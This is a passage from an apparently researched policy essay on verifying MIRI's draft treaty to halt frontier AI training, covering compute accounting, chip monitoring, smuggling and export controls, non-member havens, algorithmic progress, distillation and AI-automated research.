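3. They measure how much work the chips could have done in total, and subtract the work they have confirmed.
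4. If the remainder is too small for a banned training run, the site passes.

A training run at the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time at 40 per cent utilisation. A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would use 8 per cent of them, which a careful audit should notice. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same run would use 0.08 per cent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the data centre of that name at 1.475 million H100-equivalents by late November 2026, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. An audit that left 1 per cent of that data centre's annual chip-hours unexplained could miss more than a hundred such runs.

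Compute accounting therefore works better for a treaty with a high threshold than for the MIRI draft. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for rules on thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the draft's limit. To enforce the draft's limit at a very large site, inspectors would need additional restrictions, such as slow links between groups of chips or prior approval of all training code.

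### Re-running the declared work

Inspectors can test an entry in the register by repeating part of the job. An operator training a model saves its parameters at regular intervals. Inspectors choose one interval, rerun the training from the parameters saved at its start, using the declared code and data, and check whether they arrive at the next saved version. They don't have to repeat the whole run, because the operator cannot predict which part they will choose.

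Inspectors need somewhere to repeat the calculations they are checking. Scher and Thiergart say this should be done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose building small clusters for the purpose, physically protected by both parties. An operator might also write code and choose data that look harmless but still produce something forbidden, or that pass the test without matching the real job. Researchers have yet to develop reliable tests for such tricks. The calculations may not repeat exactly either, so inspectors have to allow small differences without leaving room for fraud.

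Even perfect re-running proves only that the declared work took place, and the chips may also have done other work. An operator could declare a legal job that seems to occupy all its chips, but run it more efficiently than it admits and use the time saved for banned training. To detect this, inspectors would have to know how fast the legal job could run on those chips, and Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved problems.

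### Measuring power and network traffic

Power meters can help check an operator's claim that, say, half its chips are idle, because a chip uses more electricity when it is performing calculations than when it is idle. Such claims need checking because idle time is common. Epoch AI says that AI data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, partly because of idle time and maintenance. Engineers can add meters to existing data centres without replacing the chips.

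It is much harder to tell from power alone what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could probably defeat attempts to do this. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code. The inspectors could then record how known jobs affect the measurements at that site and compare later readings with those records.

Network taps provide more detail. These devices copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can check whether it fits the declared work. A tap could also detect a job missing from the register. Baker and colleagues say engineers might be able to fit taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require new hardware around each chip. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could use the captured data to prove that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

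### Controls built into the chips

The most complete record could come from the chip itself. Many processors already use secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Some AI chips also offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip works on it. Developers could extend these features so that a chip logged what it did and signed the log. Inspectors could then check the log against the rules without seeing the model.

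These features protect companies from thieves today, but a treaty would need them to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who may be a government with its own laboratories. The other parties would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China might suspect that an American chip contained a back door, and the United States might suspect the same of a Chinese one. If existing chips proved too insecure, their owners would have to replace them.

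An intermediate option is to add a secure processor beside an existing chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory and restrict which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if anybody tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

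### Six layers and their maturity

Baker and colleagues organise these technical methods into three layers of verification, and add three that depend on people:

| Layer | What it would do | Maturity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record the chip's work for confidential checks | Basic versions common; not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | Devices and analysis need development |
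| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Check declared jobs and account for total capacity | Sensors, fraud tests and trusted clusters need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistent accounts | Well-established elsewhere; depends on whether people can lie successfully |
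| National intelligence | Detect violations through informants, intercepted signals and hacking | In use for other purposes; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues argue that each of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They base this on published research, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis. They concede that violators could probably get around all three technical layers until much more research and testing is done. The six layers are also not fully independent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the same staff, so a state that selected loyal people for a project would weaken both.

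If a treaty began soon, people would have to do much of what the devices cannot yet do. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology, so inspectors could live at a site, examine its code and disconnect cables. Such access would expose commercial and military secrets. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues want to develop methods that protect confidential information and to limit verification to large-scale computing. They also want a monitoring device to be able to shut down chips only if several parties approve, because one government could otherwise use the inspection system to disable another's data centres.

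## What changes when the work is spread over several countries?

A violator could also divide a project among several countries, so that no government had all of it on its territory. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. If the project were doing banned research, officials in the first country might see only a firm paying a foreign employee, those in the second a programmer working from home, and those in the third a data centre with a paying customer.

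### Making each state answer for its part

Article VIII of the MIRI draft requires each state to prevent Banned Research by anyone in its jurisdiction. Paragraph 4 adds that parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" such research, and lists many forms of help, including funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and providing chips. In the example, the company's home state would be responsible for the funding and supervision, the employee's state for the research, and the third state for hosting the chips, regardless of where the decisive step happened.

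The wording is narrower than this purpose. Paragraph 4 prohibits assistance by "Parties", which are states. MIRI reads it as binding people and companies too, wherever they go, but the text doesn't expressly require a state to stop a private company from funding banned research abroad. The paragraph also covers only Banned Research. Each state is responsible for Controlled Research, which may continue under monitoring, "within its jurisdiction", but the draft doesn't specify which state should monitor a project in three jurisdictions. Similarly, a state must report large training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so if a company and the data centre it uses are in different states, each state might expect the other to report.

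Recognising that separate jobs belong to the same training run is a bigger difficulty. A developer could use distributed training to split a banned run of 10^24 FLOP into slightly more than a hundred jobs in different countries, each small enough to need no permission. Inspectors at each data centre might find only a job that looked legal.

The draft treaty's Information Consolidation division could connect the parts of a project spread over several countries, because it would receive declarations and intelligence from all the parties. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. But Scher and colleagues deliberately impose no duty to conduct surveillance. They argue that every state already has a strong reason to look for superintelligence projects. That is plausible for the two largest powers, but a small state that hosts one fragment may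 have less reason to look, since it would be spending money to investigate its own customers.

Secrecy rules could also keep the fragments of evidence apart. Under the "third party rule", an intelligence agency that receives information from another may not pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting such practices to protect the secrets that inspectors learn. But if two agencies each held part of the evidence, both would have to consent before anyone could compare the parts.

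### Renting chips abroad

American export controls provide evidence of how work escapes notice when it crosses borders. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. One of the largest suppliers was Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and that it may also have smuggled some chips into China.

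The United States has closed this route in stages. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is located elsewhere. It was unclear whether this covered chips that a non-Chinese company bought and then rented to Chinese customers. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register required applicants for certain licences to list any remote users from China and seven other places.

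A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, as BIS (2026) puts it in its announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
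- "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is about 758 H100s by the MIRI draft's conversion.
- Data centres that share work and data "as a unified whole" count together.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, because of the risk that buyers will divert them.

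The rule is much too loose to enforce the MIRI draft's limits. A customer could stay below the threshold with 757 H100s and, at 40 per cent utilisation, perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. If the customer rented from several competing companies, it isn't clear that their data centres would count as linked just because one customer trained a model across them.

The rule depends on who the customer is, whereas the MIRI draft depends mainly on what the chips compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies check their customers' identities. Treaty inspectors would need those checks too. Inspectors can re-run a job to confirm what one data centre computed, but the customer's identity may be the only link between that job and jobs in other countries.

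### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Estimates of chip smuggling to China have risen sharply. The think tank CNAS (June 2025) reported that a search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The central estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. Grunewald puts smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together at almost half.

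Some of the evidence appears only when someone compares two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, because an importing country may record where goods were made while the exporting country records where they went next. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, likewise had to combine Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted chips reach China, and attributes much of the smugglers' success to poor coordination between jurisdictions.

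Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips. When investigators found restricted chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up between 4 and 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, so smuggling may be small relative to global sales but very large relative to China's supply.

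On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also said Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips.

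Huang's account of Megaspeed shows how little a manufacturer can establish by itself. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang testified that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes there, which Nvidia could not force it to open (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

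### What a treaty could do differently

China never agreed to US export controls and has no duty to help enforce them. Under a treaty, both countries would accept the same limits and let each other check compliance. Chinese customs officers would have to report arriving chips, Malaysian officers would have to report departing ones, and inspectors could insist on opening the boxes. The smuggling figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips private traders could move between states that were both trying to stop them.

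They are also a poor guide to what a cheating government could do. The Chinese import records were available for comparison because nobody had suppressed them. A state that wanted to hide a project could falsify its customs data and tell its police to leave the smugglers alone.

Past smuggling would complicate the first count of chips even if every government were honest. The sales records for a smuggled chip might end in Malaysia while the chip was in China. If China failed to declare it, the chip would appear to be missing from Malaysia, and inspectors might search the wrong country. They would need to compare total world production with total world declarations, as well as checking each country. Chinese owners might also be reluctant to declare smuggled chips unless the United States promised not to punish them or demand the chips back.

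### States outside the treaty

A state that never joined would have no duty to declare anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this mainly by controlling hardware:

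| What a party wants to supply | To another party | To a state outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally allowed, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |
| Remote use of AI chips in a party's data centre | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring |

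The rules for manufacturing equipment are stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. Without these rules, a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. A departing country would also have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

The rule for other advanced chips seems too broad. The draft defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and many cars. Read literally, the rule would require international authorisation to sell a phone to someone in a country outside the treaty.

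If outsiders can rent monitored chips remotely, they have less reason to buy smuggled ones, and inspectors can check what they compute. But MIRI hopes to attract new members by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, and that offer is worth less if outsiders can rent similar chips. Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban outsiders from renting chips or even from using AI models online.

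As further incentives, MIRI proposes that rich members give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their monitoring costs, which could otherwise deter small countries from joining. It also proposes that members could ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty, so that companies there could not undercut competitors that had to follow its rules.

### Could a state or a criminal group become a haven?

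Critics object that a single uncooperative country could become a haven for the chips, money and researchers that the treaty had displaced. MIRI accepts that partial membership would leave some risk. But it argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make the most advanced AI chips, which are what a haven would need most. A haven would have to rely on old or smuggled chips.

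MIRI also wants researchers to remain bound by the duty not to assist banned research when they go abroad. A researcher who moved to a haven to continue such work would risk arrest, although member states normally could not arrest them until they left. Former AI developers would be offered paid work on safer research, which would make them more expensive for a haven to recruit. If these measures failed, members could turn to sanctions and, eventually, force.

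The smuggling evidence weakens the first part of MIRI's reply. If a haven obtained one per cent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China, it would have 6,600 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. A treaty backed by both China and the United States should allow far less smuggling than American export controls do, but even a small amount would let a haven exceed the draft's training limit. Exceeding the limit would not give the haven superintelligence, which might need far more computing, but the haven would have years to improve its methods.

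A criminal group would be harder to deal with than a state in one respect, because it could not join the treaty and the benefits of membership would not tempt it. The reader who raised the example of a drug cartel with MIRI added that superintelligence would look like a more attractive prize once everyone else had stopped pursuing it. MIRI's plan to suppress smuggling and recruitment would probably work better against a cartel than against a state. A cartel could probably hide a few hundred chips, but a site with 10,000 H100s would need up to 20 megawatts of electricity, and it would be difficult to draw that much for years unless a government helped or at least tolerated it.

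### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims it as its territory and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party to an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan does not belong to that treaty but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. International inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

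This precedent solves the membership problem but leaves others. The draft normally bars anyone outside the treaty from getting chipmaking equipment, so Taiwan's factories would need an explicit exemption to keep buying the Dutch machines they depend on. Inspection would also be more delicate. The nuclear arrangement gives China no part in inspecting Taiwan, but under a treaty on superintelligence, China would need assurance that no chips were leaving Taiwanese factories unrecorded. Cameras and inspectors from other countries might provide it without sending Chinese officials to the island, if China agreed to rely on them.

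### Data centres on foreign soil

Companies are also building some of the largest new data centres outside their home countries. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines the risks for the United States. The host government may have legal powers to obtain data or change how a site operates, and it gains leverage because moving a data centre is expensive. The sites may also be hard to defend. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East.

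The MIRI draft makes each party responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", which could mean both the country where a data centre stands and the country whose company owns it. If both were parties, they could agree on which of them would declare the site. If the host country stayed out of the treaty, the owner's government could order the company to switch off its chips or admit inspectors, but the host could block access to the site or seize the building. Inspectors might then be unable to reach the chips even though everyone knew where they were.

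MIRI therefore considers it vital for every country with very large numbers of advanced chips to join, and it expects most to do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China. Governments could also act before any treaty exists. The United States already attaches conditions to export licences for advanced chips, so it could require foreign hosts to accept international inspections if a treaty later came into force. This would be easier to negotiate before the chips arrived.

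## How far could a party get without a large new training run?

A violator that hides chips, scatters them or rents them abroad is still trying to carry out a large training run, which it might not need. It could look for methods that use less computing, improve an existing model, or use AI systems for the research. A small undeclared cluster would be enough for much of this, and the violator could do some of it in a declared data centre while appearing to obey the rules.

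### How fast do methods improve?

The MIRI draft relies on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They calculated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

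If the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). A run of 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can finish in a week or two, would then produce a model as good as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. The limit on undeclared clusters would weaken too, since after two and a half years a single H100 could do the work that takes sixteen today. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

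Inspectors would have some warning of a steady decline in the computing needed for training, but not of a sudden drop. The usual example of a sudden drop is the transformer, the neural network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They think more such drops are possible because today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things.

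Most later estimates are similar or higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, a measure that includes gains from post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates with halving times between six and eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct comparison of models that matched earlier ones with less computing. It found yearly savings from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence shoddy but offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of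 twofold to 50-fold.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI post by Scher. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how quickly the least computing any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. One reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed both and got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

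Scher uses "this kind" to mean catching up, or how fast later developers can reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Later developers know that level is possible, can often read how it was reached, and can train on the first model's answers. A developer trying to go beyond the best existing model has none of these advantages. This matters under a halt because no legal project would be building more capable models. A secret project might improve at the faster, catch-up rate until it matched the best models from before the treaty, but after that it would have to make the discoveries itself.

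### Do small projects benefit as much as large ones?

The estimates above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and found that the innovations they tested together reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than 100, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had calculated for 2012 to 2023.

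Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the size of the training run. Even within their small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as runs got larger. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, it might be only 20-fold. They also report that Ho and colleagues found a 60-fold gain from switching to transformers. The MIRI draft cites 7.2-fold, so it may understate how large a single jump can be.

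None of the models in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of computing. Still, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, limits on computing would also slow the improvement of methods, as they suggest. That would help a treaty, but less than it first appears, because their figure for 2023 is almost exactly the draft's Monitored Threshold. A small secret project could therefore already use nearly all of the gains they describe. It would have more trouble finding new methods whose benefits appear only in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and increases it a thousandfold at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale would have no reason to think it was special.

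Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the effects of replacing a 2019 model design with a recent one and replacing 2019 web text with a recent collection. Taken at face value, this small experiment suggests that most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from the text. Epoch AI also thinks data accounts for most of the gains, and notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on it. A treaty cannot take back the improved collections that developers have already published.

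The rate of progress decides how long the draft's limits would stay useful. This table shows how soon a run at the Monitored Threshold would do the work of one at the Strict Threshold today:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the figure comes from | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption for a world with a treaty | 11.4 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 |
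| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median, for catching up | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average, for catching up | 1.1 |

All but the first row describe a world in which thousands of researchers work openly and with plenty of chips. Even the progress in the first row would use up the hundredfold gap between the thresholds within the decades that MIRI wants the halt to last. The draft allows for this by letting the inspectorate lower the thresholds, but inspectors could do so in time only if they knew how far secret research had advanced.

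### How many chips does it take to find a better method?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study from MIRI, suggests that small projects can often discover new methods. These methods would threaten a treaty less if only large projects could discover them. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the reported experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and calculated the combined speed of the chips.

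About two thirds of the innovations used less capacity than 16 H100s, and about two thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett found that stricter caps would still have let about half through, whether set at eight H100s or at the computing used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

The transformer is among the innovations that took little computation to develop. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Today one H100, at 40 per cent of its top speed, could repeat all their experiments in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation and needed only brief test runs. Some of the nine still required a lot of hardware at once. The developers of ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training records among many chips, tested it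 on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as laws. Barnett also lists several gaps in the evidence. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the figures don't include the earlier research behind each idea or later tests in bigger models. The study also excludes post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret. The true amount of computing is therefore higher than the reported amount. But the researchers who developed these methods had no particular reason to limit their use of computing. With fewer chips, they would probably have run smaller experiments, abandoned bad ideas sooner, and looked for improvements that took little computing to test.

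Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations also rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and the draft's limits would block most such innovations. But Barnett suspects that researchers used more computing partly because they had more, in which case the trend would be a poor guide to how much they need.

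A better objection to the study is that an idea has little value until someone shows it works in a large model. Epoch AI gives two examples from post-training. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to reason at length, would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but both became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Testing such ideas in declared data centres would be risky, because inspectors would examine the code of any run above 10^22 FLOP.

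This would hold back a rogue academic much more than a state. The low end of MIRI's guess for how many H100s might go uncounted is 10,000. In a year, that many could run about 12,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, or about 125 of 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to test ideas at the scale of DeepSeek-V3's predecessors, and at a much larger scale than most of the papers Barnett studied used.

### Starting from a model that already exists

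A violator can also skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from somebody else's model and improving it through post-training, which has become a powerful way to do so. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some tests of science and mathematics, the first reasoning models improved on ordinary models by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. It also cites a 2023 study in which individual post-training techniques usually gave gains equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase.

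The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training can prevent a company from using a declared data centre to turn an old model into a much stronger one. This restriction is substantial because developers have been using more and more compute for reinforcement learning. The limit can do little about smaller changes. Anyone may post-train a downloaded model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling inspectors. If someone found a technique that made existing models much better and needed little compute, every owner of a published model could apply it, and the only rule that could prevent this would be the ban on the research needed to find the technique.

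It is also unclear whether the draft's limit on a "post-training run" covers several runs on the same model combined. If each run counts separately, an owner could make a large change through a series of small, legal runs. The draft is also unclear about how to count reinforcement learning. If producing the model's attempts at problems took four times as much computing as the updates, as it did for INTELLECT-2, a run with 10^23 FLOP of updates would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Inspectors and developers would need to agree in advance on which number counts toward the limit.

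Distillation gets around the FLOP count more directly. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student needs much less computing because it learns from carefully chosen examples instead of raw web text. In an early case described by Epoch AI, researchers distilled the language model BERT into DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a modern model, a student could come close to DeepSeek-V3 with about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Strict Threshold. There is no strong reason to expect exactly that ratio, but such savings partly explain why developers catch up so fast. Epoch AI suspects that distillation may have helped DeepSeek to approach OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less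 training compute.

A model trained only to copy another doesn't surpass it. Distillation alone would spread existing capabilities to more people and smaller clusters, but it wouldn't bring anyone closer to superintelligence than the best model already in use. Training on synthetic data, which is text that an AI writes or improves, could take a model somewhat further, especially if a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

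Under the draft, companies may keep selling access to their existing models, so a distiller could collect answers as an ordinary customer. Companies can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a patient distiller could spread its questions across many accounts. IFP, an American think tank, recommends in a report on automated AI research that several US agencies help companies counter what it calls "adversarial distillation". IFP's aim is American competitiveness, but the same help would serve a treaty.

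Stealing a model's weights is simpler still. The thief gets everything the training produced without training anything, so the limits on training do not apply until the thief tries to improve the model. The most valuable targets would be unreleased models that companies use internally. A halt would keep those models valuable for longer, since nobody could lawfully build a better one. The draft would also create new places to steal from, because the inspectorate may request copies of the models it monitors. IFP wants the US government to agree on security standards for weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that companies are far from able to stop a determined state.

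A party that steals or downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters at one byte each, with some room to spare. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore legally run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

### Can AI systems do the research?

The MIRI draft relies on the 2025 assumption that AI could not yet do much to speed up AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best direct test since then. It measures how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill it calls experimental research taste.

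In each test, the AI system acts as a researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second AI writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The second AI is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which lets the test compare researchers' choice of experiments separately from coding skill. The eight tasks include selecting data for pre-training, adapting existing models, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the details of the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them.

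They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same programmer and the same budgets, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023, usually six times on each task, and found the following:

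| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, relative to the experts | 2.3 times | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Time for the efficiency of leading models to double, 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months | 6.6 to 54 |
| Time for it to double since December 2025 | 3 months | 1.7 to 5.0 |
| Time for final scores to double, whole period | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 |

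Final scores have not started improving faster, so the main recent change is that models reach good results sooner. Models were also much cheaper than experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

Real AI research is harder than these tasks. Each task came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier researchers rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although four tasks were too few to be sure of the drop. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and seldom repeated an experiment to check. The tasks didn't require deciding which problem was worth solving or managing experiments on thousands of chips.

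Novelty is harder to judge. The two researchers had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human submissions either. Most people and most of the better models succeeded by combining known techniques. A 40-hour task may be too short for anyone to invent something, so this result is weak evidence about whether AI systems could discover something as important as the transformer. It does show that they can combine and adjust existing methods, which is much of what a research team does.

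The small scale of these tasks is a concern for a treaty. Forty hours on an H100 at full speed comes to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a seventieth of the amount that would require approval. Sixteen H100s could complete between 1,200 and 3,500 such projects a year, depending on how long the chips sat idle between experiments. The AI researcher would need other chips to run on, but those could be in a declared data centre, with the researcher accessed as a commercial service.

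Other evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up research, but doesn't establish by how much. IFP reports that Anthropic's models beat human researchers at speeding up the training of AI models when both had the same amount of time. On an open problem in AI safety, the models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. The research organisation METR forecasts that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of the tasks in AI research and development by 2032. But independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI's overall capabilities as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggested one. Partial automation may so far have only kept progress on its existing trend.

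The 2025 assumption has therefore failed for the design of small experiments, which is an important part of AI research. It may still hold for the research as a whole, since there is no public evidence of AI systems advancing the frontier without people.

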